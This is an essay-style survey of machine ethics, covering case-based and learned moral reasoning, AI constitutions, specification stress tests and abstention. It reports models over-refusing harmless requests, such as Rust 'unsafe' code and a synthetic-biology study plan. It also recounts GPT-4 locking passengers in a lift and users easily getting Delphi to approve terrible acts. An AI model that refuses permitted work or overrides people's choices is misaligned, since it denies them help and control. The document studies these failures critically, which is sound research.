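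Four cases were enough because an unseen case could only be another combination of the same three duties. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, remarks that the principle is short enough for people to reason with but covers a very limited domain.

### GenEth

The Andersons then built GenEth, which helps ethicists develop a principle for any type of dilemma with two possible acts. In one example, a car can take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving his lane or about to hit something. One driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The ethicist scores each act on each duty, using a positive number if the act fulfils the duty and a negative one if it violates it. She judges that the car should leave this driver in control.

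| Duty | Leave the driver in control | Take over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 1 | −1 | 2 |

GenEth starts with a principle under which every act is preferable to every other. Each verdict supplies a comparison the principle should accept, such as "leaving this driver in control is better than taking over", and the reverse, which it should reject. The program makes the principle stricter until it rejects all the reversed comparisons. If the principle then also rejects a correct comparison, the program adds an alternative clause that accepts it.

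From six driving cases, GenEth learned that one act is preferable to the other if any of these is true:

- It scores at least 1 more on staying in lane.
- It scores at least 1 more on preventing collisions.
- It scores at least 1 more on preventing imminent harm.
- It scores at least 1 more on keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 less on preventing harm.
- It scores no more than 1 less on any of these: staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

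Leaving the hospital driver in control is preferable because it scores 2 more on preventing harm than taking over does. Taking over scores 2 more on the speed limit, but the clause about speeding doesn't apply because taking over scores lower on preventing harm.

The hospital run was one of the six training cases, though. Consider a new case in which a child runs into the road and the driver swerves out of his lane to miss her. If the car took over, it would stay in its lane and hit her. Suppose leaving the driver in control scores 2 more on autonomy, collisions and harm, while taking over scores 2 more on staying in lane. Leaving the driver in control is preferable under the clause about harm, but taking over is preferable under the clause about lanes, because that clause has no exception for harm. The principle therefore ranks each act above the other.

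GenEth didn't add the exception, because staying in lane didn't conflict with anyone's safety in any of the six cases. The Andersons acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases doesn't cover every way these situations can interact, and they expect more cases to refine it.

A simpler method would have done better here. If we give staying in lane and preventing harm double weight and add up the differences, the total favours the ethicist's answer in all six training cases and also favours the swerve. The Andersons rejected fixed weights, saying they had proved in earlier work that weights can't capture how duties interact in general, though Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as adding up weighted scores. The Andersons may be right about the general case, but two methods can agree on every training case and disagree about the next one, so we can't tell from the training cases alone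 which method to trust.

### Asking the ethicists

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders, and patients who refuse treatment. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

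This is a good score, but much of it has little to do with unseen cases. About 60 per cent of the questions came from the cases GenEth had learned from, and the principle it learns fits all of those cases. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and he agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. If all 17 disagreements were about the 11 or so unseen questions, agreement among all five ethicists on those questions would have been only 69 per cent.

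Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features stand out more. That would probably raise agreement, but it would make the test less realistic, because drivers in new situations have to work out for themselves which features matter.

### Guarini's neural network

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, used a small neural network, a program made of simple connected units, and gave it no duties or scores. Training adjusted the strength of the connections until the outputs matched the answers he wanted. Dancy had suggested that such networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes one of Guarini's attempts to test this.

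In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also included a motive, such as revenge or self-defence, or a consequence, such as saving many innocent lives. There were 14 motives and consequences in all. The network received the description one phrase at a time and had to output 1 if the act was permissible and −1 if it was not. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. It learned much better when he trained it to classify each case as the phrases came in, instead of only at the end.

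Some of the cases are based on an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought it would be permissible to disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Some critics reply that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion kills.

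Guarini, who takes no side on abortion himself, gave the network the critics' answers. In four training cases, somebody escaped an imposed burden by allowing another person to die, and he labelled these permissible. In four others, somebody escaped such a burden by killing, and he labelled these impermissible. The test included 33 new cases of each kind, and the network classified all 66 the same way as the training cases. That is a good result from so few examples, but these cases were only a quarter of the test, and the result shows only that the network's answers matched the labels.

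Guarini also examined the 24 numbers the network used internally to represent each case. In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this case as impermissible, but its 24 numbers were closer to those for the permissible cases than the impermissible ones. Guarini suggests that something similar may happen in people who oppose abortion after rape but change their minds when they hear about the violinist. This is speculative, and he accepts that measuring closeness differently might give a different result.

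### Did the network learn principles?

Guarini then tested what the network had learned. When he entered "Jack kills Jill" with no motive or consequence, the output was "impermissible". All the complete training cases had included a motive or consequence, though the phrase-by-phrase training may have exposed the network to such fragments. Next he replaced the verb with an input the network had never received, so the case was, in effect, that Jill did something unspecified to Jack, which freed her from an imposed burden. The output was "permissible".

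He concludes that killing counted against an act, freedom from a burden counted in its favour, and killing outweighed freedom when a case had both. Revenge and the suffering of innocent people also moved a case towards "impermissible", while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards "permissible".

The network supports part of Dancy's suggestion, since it classified new cases without being given a moral principle. But Guarini thinks principles still best describe what it learned. Each feature always counts on the same side, like a factor in Horty's basic model, but its weight can vary. For example, many people think planning makes a murder worse. But when an army defending its country plans its attacks carefully to stay within the laws of war, the planning may make the killing less bad. On Guarini's view, killing can count against the act in both cases, but by different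 amounts.

This isn't strong evidence against Dancy, because Guarini chose the cases and the labels. If he weighs features this way, a network that learns from him probably will too. A network trained on cases in which the same feature sometimes counts for an act and sometimes against it might learn a different pattern. Guarini also calls his network a "crude, simplistic, toy-like approximation" of how people classify situations quickly. His experiments still show that a system can learn something very like a principle when nobody has stated one. This fits Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument that people who learn the word "right" must pick up some pattern.

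### What the vocabulary leaves out

SIROCCO, the Andersons' programs and Guarini's network could all handle new combinations of the features people had chosen for them, but not features outside that set. If Jill lets Jack die to save many innocent people, Guarini's network receives the same input whether Jack is four or forty. A bribe could not affect SIROCCO's output if SIROCCO's language had no way to record it.

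Guarini's network classified Jill's act as permissible even though the case left blank what she had done to Jack. If the missing word had been "tortured", most people would have disagreed. The network had no input for torture, so its answer could depend only on the freedom that Jill gained.

GenEth is more flexible, because "prevent harm" is a much broader feature than "out of revenge". A danger that nobody foresaw can still affect the answer if someone recognises it as a harm and scores it, but that is the hardest part of the work. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) found that the demonstrations of GenEth, Arkin's governor and similar systems either assessed the situation with very simple methods or were given the assessment ready-made.

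Dennis and Fisher point out that nobody yet understands what makes an ethical feature suitable. In a later version of GenEth for a care robot, one feature was readiness, which mostly meant how much charge the robot had, and another was "good".

The Andersons did have a way to add features. If an ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then either correct an answer or identify a difference between the cases, which may be a feature that nobody had listed. This is a sensible way to find gaps, and Guarini's network could not do it. However, it only works while an ethicist is entering cases. Once the principle is in a car, no ethicist is there to object when two situations with identical scores get the same answer.

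### Acting only where ethicists agree

The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they recommend keeping humans involved in such cases. They expect agreement to be common in the work robots are likely to do, because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other.

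Letting machines act only where ethicists agree would keep them out of some of the hardest disputes, but this depends on how much agreement is required. If a simple majority of the five ethicists had been enough in the Andersons' test, the machine could have acted in all 28 dilemmas. If all five had had to agree, it would have had to leave 11 of them to a person. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx. The Andersons now think machines are less likely to be used for this dilemma because it is so sensitive.

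Tolmeijer and colleagues object that a decision not to act is also a moral choice, and that people lose the benefits of a machine when it doesn't act. As with Arkin's governor, the harm done by not acting depends on the setting. A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine can call a nurse when it is in doubt, but a self-driving car that is about to hit someone has no time to consult anyone.

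The Andersons' rule also gives no protection when the machine is used in a case the ethicists haven't seen, even if they agreed about every case they have. All five might agree that a car should correct a driver who drifts out of his lane on an empty road. A car that relied on their agreement could then stop a driver from swerving to avoid a child, if nobody had asked them about that.

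## How language models handle unfamiliar dilemmas

A language model can take in features of a case that nobody listed in advance, which SIROCCO, GenEth and Guarini's network could not do. If a user describes a driver who swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, the model's input includes the child even if no programmer ever thought about children. But the model can give a fact no weight, or too much, so researchers still have to test it on cases unlike those it learned from.

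### Where a model's rules come from

A language model learns to predict text, and it picks up a good deal about right and wrong from the books and websites in its training data. Developers can add to this by training it on questions with approved answers, much as Guarini did with Jack and Jill. They can also write a document about how the model should behave and use it in training. The model can also be given the document when it answers, so that it can reason about what the text requires.

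The best-known way to train a model with a document is Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Developers start with a model that follows any instruction and ask it for something harmful. A copy of the model criticises the answer using one principle picked at random from the document, and the original model rewrites the answer. After several rounds with different principles, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model then writes pairs of answers, a judge model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a random principle, and the developers use these choices to train the new model further.

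A model with this training doesn't have to look anything up. People can read the document but not what the model learned from it, which is spread over billions of numbers. In Arkin's governor, by contrast, the computer applies the same formula that people check.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tested how well a model can learn to make moral judgements from examples alone. They trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, such as "helping a friend" (good) and "helping a friend spread fake news" (bad). The judgements came from crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), most of whom were educated white Americans.

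Delphi gave the crowdworkers' answer to 92.8 per cent of the questions it had not seen, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. However, the unseen questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so few of them can have raised a new moral problem. Delphi was also trained on judgements from the same sort of people who supplied the answers. The older GPT-3's score rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when the researchers gave it some sample judgements first, which suggests that many of its earlier errors came from a lack of guidance about the kind of answer expected. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent with a thousandth of its 1.7 million training examples, and the rest added only about six points.

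In a second test, more relevant to new dilemmas, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple act. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. When the added context made people's judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's answers always moved in the same direction, and by the right amount in 74.5 per cent of cases. Nobody had given Delphi a rule about bears with a list of exceptions, so this is good evidence that a system can learn from examples how features interact, as particularists would hope.

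The kind of training example also mattered. Delphi scored 89.7 per cent after training on a mixture that included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", and 87.1 per cent after training on simple acts alone, even though the mixture was seven times smaller. This fits the earlier worry about a system trained on ten thousand promises, all made freely, since a model is more likely to learn that circumstances matter if its examples include them.

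Delphi still made mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues say unusual questions, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", exposed them. When members of the public tried Delphi, they easily got it to approve of terrible things. According to the Carnegie Council, it also labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that it had trouble with lawbreaking, such as distinguishing a driver who runs a red light in an emergency from one who is just in a hurry.

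The researchers tried two repairs. For one, they collected questions that Delphi had got wrong in public, asked crowdworkers for the right answers, and trained it again. This helps only with the kinds of mistakes that somebody has already noticed.

The other repair combined Delphi with ten written moral principles, such as a rule against killing. The combined system splits a situation into parts, collects verdicts from Delphi and the principles on the parts and the whole, and looks for the final judgement that leaves the fewest serious contradictions. For "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", the greater good counts in favour, but Delphi's verdict on genocide and the rule against killing count against. This reverses the mixed view's usual approach to strange cases, in which judgement corrects rules. The rules can help here because a system that has learned from ordinary life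 can go badly wrong in unfamiliar cases, where "do not kill" still applies.

### Rules with exceptions

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether models can tell when to break a rule, using 148 short stories about three rules. The first, against jumping queues, came from the experiments by Awad and colleagues. The second was against damaging other people's property, which they tested with odd offers, such as a stranger who will pay a man a million dollars to paint his neighbour's front door blue. They invented the third, a summer camp's ban on cannonballing into the pool, and gave a reason for it, such as that the splashes would ruin the children's art nearby.

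In 58 of the stories, most human participants accepted breaking the rule. For example, about 70 per cent would let a child cannonball to escape a bee. In the other 90 stories, most wanted the rule kept. The table gives rough results for the models, calculated from the average scores that Jin and colleagues published.

| System | Exceptions it accepted, out of 58 | Exceptions it wrongly made, out of 90 | Correct overall |
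|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the rule | 0 | 0 | 61% |
| Delphi (2021 version) | 2 | 1 | 61% |
| InstructGPT | 6 | 1 | 64% |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 24 | 17 | 66% |

Delphi, which does well on ordinary questions, was barely better than always applying the rule as written. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, was not much better. When the researchers asked it to explain its answers, it usually quoted the rule and ignored whatever was unusual about the story. For example, it prohibited cannonball jumps even on a day when there was no art class to disturb.

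The guiding questions had InstructGPT address the rule's purpose, and who would gain or lose if someone broke it, before giving a verdict. It then accepted four times as many exceptions, including many more that people would reject, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Jin and colleagues report a large gain on their main score because that score penalises a model for making nearly all its mistakes in one direction. That penalty is fair, but the questions seem to have made the model more likely to permit rule-breaking without making it much better at identifying when to do so.

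The model did worst when asked whether an act went against the purpose of the rule, scoring slightly below random guessing. Anyone deciding whether to let the ambulance into the park has to answer this question.

These models are several generations old, and later ones are far better at this sort of reading, so the study's method is now more useful than its scores. The invented rule is especially valuable because a model can't have learned from its training data when people accept exceptions to it.

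### Familiar dilemmas with a changed detail

A model can also go wrong by following a precedent that no longer fits. Well-known dilemmas in medical ethics probably appear many times in a model's training data, usually with the same answer. *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on familiar scenarios and lateral thinking puzzles with altered details. The models often gave the familiar answer anyway. *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025), a report in the trade magazine MLO, adds that they sometimes failed to detect that anything had changed.

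When parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, the usual answer is that doctors may ask a court to overrule them if the child would otherwise die. If the parents agree to the transfusion, a model that still recommends going to court is wrong, because there is no refusal to overrule.

A much simpler program, built on Horty's model, could avoid this mistake. If the earlier decision was made because the parents refused, and these parents have not refused, the precedent is not binding. The language model has all the facts, including ones that nobody would have thought to list, but nothing forces it to check whether the old reason still applies.

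Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where some of the researchers work, compares the errors to the quick, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasted with slower analysis. The comparison may be right, but slower reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent the errors. ChatGPT-o1, which OpenAI designed to reason at length before answering, was one of the models that made them.

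The researchers ran each question ten times across seven models, according to a passage that Mind Matters (2025) quotes from the paper, which makes the results less dependent on a single unusual answer. But they chose the scenarios to illustrate a problem, so the results show that the mistake happens but don't measure how often it would happen in a hospital. The test also becomes less useful once people have discussed the altered scenarios online, because later models can memorize the new answers and researchers then have to alter something else.

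The age of the models also matters here, and a recent paper can report results from older models. For example, *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* (Zelenski, 2026) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### Anthropic's case for judgement

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, describes two broad approaches to guiding a model. Developers can have it follow clear rules and decision procedures, or they can cultivate good judgement. Anthropic mostly chose judgement because it wants Claude to find the best action in situations that rules might fail to anticipate. Most of the document therefore explains what Claude should weigh and why.

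In its announcement, Anthropic gives a reason similar to Aristotle's. It says that people can apply specific rules poorly in unanticipated situations or follow them too rigidly, and that a model needs to understand the reasons behind its instructions to judge well in new situations. It also compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom employers trust to use their judgement rather than follow a checklist.

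The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a hospital trusts a senior surgeon partly because it has watched her work for years. It has less reason to trust her judgement in a field she has never practised in. Only tests can show whether explaining reasons to a model during training makes it behave better in new situations. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, both to produce examples and to rank answers. So Claude's judgement in a new case depends on what it has learned from those examples, as Delphi's did.

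Anthropic keeps some fixed prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints. Claude must never give meaningful help with a biological weapons attack, as Fortune (2026) reports, and it must not "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026). Anthropic says that such rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, more transparent and easier to test. With biological weapons, it would be too dangerous to learn from experience whether a model's judgment is good. A model can also obey every prohibition by declining to act, as Arkin's robot could by holding its fire.

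Anthropic can forbid Claude to weigh a prohibition against other considerations, but Claude still has to judge whether a request falls under it. A recipe for a biological weapon plainly counts as "meaningful" help with making one. It's less clear whether an explanation of how a dangerous virus spreads also counts, since a nurse may need it as much as a terrorist.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's document for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025, version of 27 October), relies more on ranking. It states that OpenAI wants its models to be useful, to avoid serious harm, and not to expose the company to legal or reputational damage. OpenAI accepts that these goals can conflict and uses a "chain of command" to handle this.

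Each policy and each instruction has a level of authority. OpenAI's own instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product with the model, then those of the user. Above all of these is a small set of hard rules that nobody can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help making a bomb, and the hard rules apply. In another, a user asks the model to "roast" him, meaning to insult him for fun. His request should generally override the policy against abuse, because that policy has a lower level of authority. OpenAI says that most of the document is guidelines that users and developers can override.

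This works like the defeasible rules for the park, but it also requires judgment, because OpenAI tells the model to follow the spirit of higher-level instructions as well as the letter. The model must also fill gaps in its instructions and be careful about side effects when it works on its own.

OpenAI's chain of command helps when two people want different things, but much less when two of the company's principles conflict at the same level. Asimov's robots got stuck in this kind of conflict.

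### Where principles conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts on a large scale. Starting from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, they had language models write requests that set two of the values against each other. In one request, a user who has to speak to his company's board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

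The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed with one another on more than 70,000.

Some of this disagreement is expected because the companies want different things from their models. The five OpenAI models are a better test because OpenAI trains them all towards one document, the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the replies against the Model Spec and took the majority verdict. In a random sample of the scenarios, the judges passed all five replies 76 per cent of the time and faulted all five 1.1 per cent of the time. Where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another, the figures were 18 and 5.1 per cent.

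When five different replies all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. The researchers found requests for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate uses in research. Refusing would go against the principle "assume best intentions", and helping would go against the principles on safety. Another request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One reply stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges faulted both for not being objective, though it's hard to say what an objective reply would have been.

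The rules can also fall short when every reply passes. A user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items. All the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges found all the replies equally acceptable, though a frightened person would find the suggestions more helpful than a bare refusal.

These requests are about offices, prices and household objects, but they are still new dilemmas if the Model Spec doesn't settle them. The study can't measure how often users raise such dilemmas, because the researchers designed every scenario to contain a conflict. They also tested models from 2024 and 2025, and companies can revise a document like the Model Spec once someone points out a gap.

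The judges often disagreed about what the Model Spec required. On average, they faulted 40 per cent of the replies. They agreed with each other about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent if they had faulted replies at random at that rate. That is about 42 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which statisticians count as moderate. In one case that people could easily argue about too, a parent wanted a home science course that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the reply because everything in it was true, and another faulted it for what it omitted.

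### Reading AI rules like statutes

He and colleagues tested some of the remedies that courts have developed over centuries for disagreements of this kind. They begin with a story in which GPT-4 operates a lift under Asimov's laws. Earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors, so when a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later interpreted the same first law differently, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good, and let them out.

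To measure such differences, the researchers took 56 rules from an earlier Claude constitution, published in 2023, and asked five openly available models whether replies in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Among the highest rates of disagreement was that for "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", on which the models disagreed more than 85 per cent of the time. It isn't obvious how a reply about removing a wine stain could comply with that rule, or whether it needs to.

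The researchers first tried to reduce disagreement by telling the models how to interpret the rules. Judges in court may follow a law's wording closely or read it in light of the law's purpose, and they also have more specific guidelines called canons. The researchers turned these approaches into twelve instructions and tested them on the five rules that divided the models most. The models generally agreed more when they all followed the same instruction, but no instruction worked best for every rule.

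Without guidance, the models tended to read rules broadly. A broad reading may help the ambulance, but it can also extend a rule to more things. A gatekeeper who reads "vehicle" broadly might turn away children on roller skates.

The second remedy was to reword the rules. The researchers measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all twelve ways of reading a rule give the same verdict, to 1, when they split evenly. A program proposed new wordings and kept those that lowered the score. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version only forbids replies that promote or condone them. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on 5,000 conversations the program had not used.

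That is a big improvement in consistency, but the rule now requires less. A strict reader could say that advice on wine stains breaks the old rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it obviously passes the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, yet a model that calmly describes a massacre without comment might break the old rule and follow the new one.

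He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee an interpretation that matches what the rule's author intended. Agreement is valuable because it lets users predict what a model will do. But if every judge agreed that the original park sign keeps out the ambulance, their agreement wouldn't help the patient.

### Collecting cases for language models

Others have proposed giving language models precedents as well as principles. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how to build a collection of precedents, using legal advice as their example. They gathered 33 questions, many from an online forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company who sells his users' data and wants a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts then discussed what would affect the right kind of answer, such as whether any players are children and whether advertisers also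 collect data.

GPT-4 used these points to write new versions of each question. In one, the advertisers collect nothing. In another, they collect data but keep it to themselves, and in a third, they share it with the company. Members of the public then rate several kinds of reply to each version, from a flat refusal to detailed advice, and can correct details that make no sense. A model given a new question could look up which replies people found appropriate for the most similar questions.

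Casuists varied one detail at a time in cases about loans, and doing the same would help a model notice which details matter. But the ratings record only which reply people preferred, not why. Without reasons, anyone who applies the collection strictly has to rely on something like the result model, which settles far fewer cases than Horty's model. Asking people which point decided their rating would be an easy way to improve the collection.

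A language model can extend the cases further by judging which ones are alike, but it may judge by their wording. This could mislead it, since someone who needs to be sick and someone who forgot his jacket may ask to go first in much the same words. When Jin and colleagues tested InstructGPT, similar wording correlated only weakly with similar verdicts across all their stories (0.19), but strongly among the stories that mentioned a bathroom (0.90).

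*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues for this approach, and its author has since begun working with Feng's team. The approach's main attraction is that people can often agree about a case without agreeing on a principle, as Jonsen and Toulmin saw in their commission. Using cases also gives a company or a majority less power to impose its principles on everyone else. Feng and colleagues proposed the approach but did not test whether models with a case collection do better on unfamiliar questions than models without one.

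### Knowing the answer and acting on it

The tests with Delphi and InstructGPT measured how well the models judged other people's conduct. A model could pass them and still behave badly when a user asks it for something, just as people can know that a lie is wrong and tell it anyway. OpenAI admits that the models it has released do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A model may fall short because it misjudges what the Spec requires, or because it judges correctly but does not act on that judgment.

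Some of the model behaviour that Zhang and colleagues describe is hard to explain by ignorance. One user wanted help with code that used "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust. The word sounds alarming but names a standard feature. Larger models refused, while smaller versions recognised that the request was harmless. The larger models presumably knew at least as much about Rust, and the researchers suspect that safety training had made them refuse too broadly.

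In another example, Claude 4 Opus refused to suggest a plan for studying synthetic biology. The researchers attribute the refusal to a separate filter that Anthropic had added to block biological risks. The refusal is therefore not evidence of whether the model itself could tell a student from a terrorist, and better moral training wouldn't have prevented it.

A direct test would give a model the same dilemma twice. Researchers would first ask what its rules require, then make the request as an ordinary user in a fresh conversation. If the model gets both wrong, it needs clearer rules or better examples. If it gives the right verdict but the wrong reply, more explanation of the rules may not help. Zhang and colleagues had some of the data for such a test, because OpenAI's o3 wrote some of the replies and was also one of the judges. Whenever o3 faulted one of its own replies after reading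 the Model Spec, it identified a failure that it hadn't avoided when writing the reply.

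## Whether an agent can tell that a case is new

Someone who uses rules for ordinary cases and fresh judgement for new ones has to know which kind he is facing. A night nurse will ring the doctor about a patient's rash only if she realises it might matter. If she mistakes it for sunburn, she will give the next dose on the chart, and the doctor won't get the chance to use his judgement.

### Warning signs

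The simplest sign that a case is new is that no rule applies to it, but this is also true of most everyday activities, such as flying a kite. An agent that stopped whenever it had no rule would therefore rarely act. If the agent has a catch-all rule, like the default against firing in Arkin's robot, some rule always applies, so the sign never appears.

A conflict between rules is a better sign that a case is new, because it may mean that nobody foresaw the combination. But many conflicts are old, such as a doctor's choice between keeping a patient's secret and warning someone in danger. Ranking the rules can also hide a conflict. In the park, the ban on crossing the old footbridge outranks the ambulance's permission to enter. If a flood leaves the bridge as the only way to a patient, and engineers have just strengthened it, the software will still apply the ban and report no conflict.

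A program that reasons from precedents can check whether its case base permits both outcomes, and flag the case as new if it does. While the case base is small, it will permit both almost every time, so the program will flag far too many cases. It will not flag a new case if the important feature is missing from its list of factors, as with the soldier who was steering a drone.

A trained system can instead measure how much an input differs from its training data. This works badly when the visible differences aren't the ones that matter morally. The system may treat an ambulance in an unusual colour as a new case but miss a convoy on its way to surrender, because it looks like any other convoy. Sometimes only the options are new. Szabo and Modgil imagine a simulation in which people judged that a driverless car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to avoid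 killing three pedestrians. The real tunnel is wide enough for the car to slide along the wall, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. The scene is nearly the same, but the old judgement no longer settles what the car should do.

Disagreement among several models or people may also indicate that a case is new. It helped Zhang and colleagues find gaps in OpenAI's rules. But people disagree about abortion, an old question, and would nearly all agree about the ambulance, which whoever wrote the sign never considered. Models trained on much the same text can also agree on the same mistake.

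### When the rule applies cleanly

None of these checks would flag the ambulance at the original park sign as a new case. Only one rule applies, so there is no conflict. If the gatekeeper has always turned vans away because they were vehicles, and nobody has listed emergencies as a factor, following his precedents would also keep the ambulance out. Ambulances are common, so this one would not look unusual on camera, and several programs that followed the sign's wording would all produce the same answer.

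To find the mistake, an agent has to compare what the rule requires with something outside the rule, such as its purpose or the harm that following it will cause. A human gatekeeper can see that a man is having a heart attack, but a program needs a record of what the rule is for and a forecast of what will happen if it follows the rule. The program also has to check cases that look routine, as this one does, which brings back much of the work the rule was supposed to save.

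One compromise is to check only when a life may be at stake. That would include the ambulance and leave out the vet on the way to the horse, an omission that is probably acceptable. The check should also cover acts that the rules permit, because a dangerous tactic like the flying wedge breaks no rule.

To tell that a case is new, an agent has to notice the morally relevant facts. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, added irrelevant stories, details and chat histories to 1,000 short moral cases. Eight language models still named much the same morally relevant features. This is encouraging, because real situations contain many irrelevant details. But an agent also needs to notice when an extra detail does matter, which the study didn't test. All the added details were meant to be irrelevant, so a model that listed the same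 features whatever was added would do perfectly.

Tests can also make the task too easy. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) warns that many of them point out the morally important features in advance, so the model doesn't have to find them.

### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets four wrong has a coverage of 80 per cent and a selective risk of 5 per cent. With a higher threshold, it might answer 50 and get one wrong, which lowers the risk to 2 per cent but leaves 50 questions for someone else to answer.

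A system's accuracy on the questions it answers and the share of questions it answers both matter. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that accuracy on answered questions leaves out the downside of abstaining. A system could get a perfect score by answering one easy question and declining the other 99.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Chow's 1970 work on balancing errors against the harm of declining to answer. In the simplest version, a system should answer only if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm of a mistake, is less than the harm of declining. If a mistake is ten times as bad as asking a person, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10 per cent.

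A model that declines to answer when unsure can also withhold many correct answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested a method that has a model question itself before committing to an answer. With a threshold of 0.90, one version declined 12.3 per cent of questions, and wrong answers fell by 4.22 percentage points, or about a third. If the method changed nothing else, roughly two-thirds of the answers it withheld would have been right.

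A threshold that works on familiar questions may fail on unfamiliar ones. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a model's raw confidence can be unreliable when the subject changes. Some methods guarantee a limit on errors, but only if the new questions could have come from the same pool as those used to set the threshold, which nobody can assume about new dilemmas. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) also reports that a threshold set with one prompt may not hold with another.

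### Does confidence track error?

The evidence is mixed on whether language models can tell when they are likely to get a factual question wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence on multiple-choice questions predicted both its mistakes and when it would decline to answer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions. Two did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its actual chance of being right. The most accurate model wasn't the one whose confidence best matched its results.

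*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a less favourable result for Google's Gemma 3 27B on a set of factual questions. If we pick one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one only about 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Across the models in the study, stated confidence was generally a better guide to whether a model would answer than to whether it would be right.

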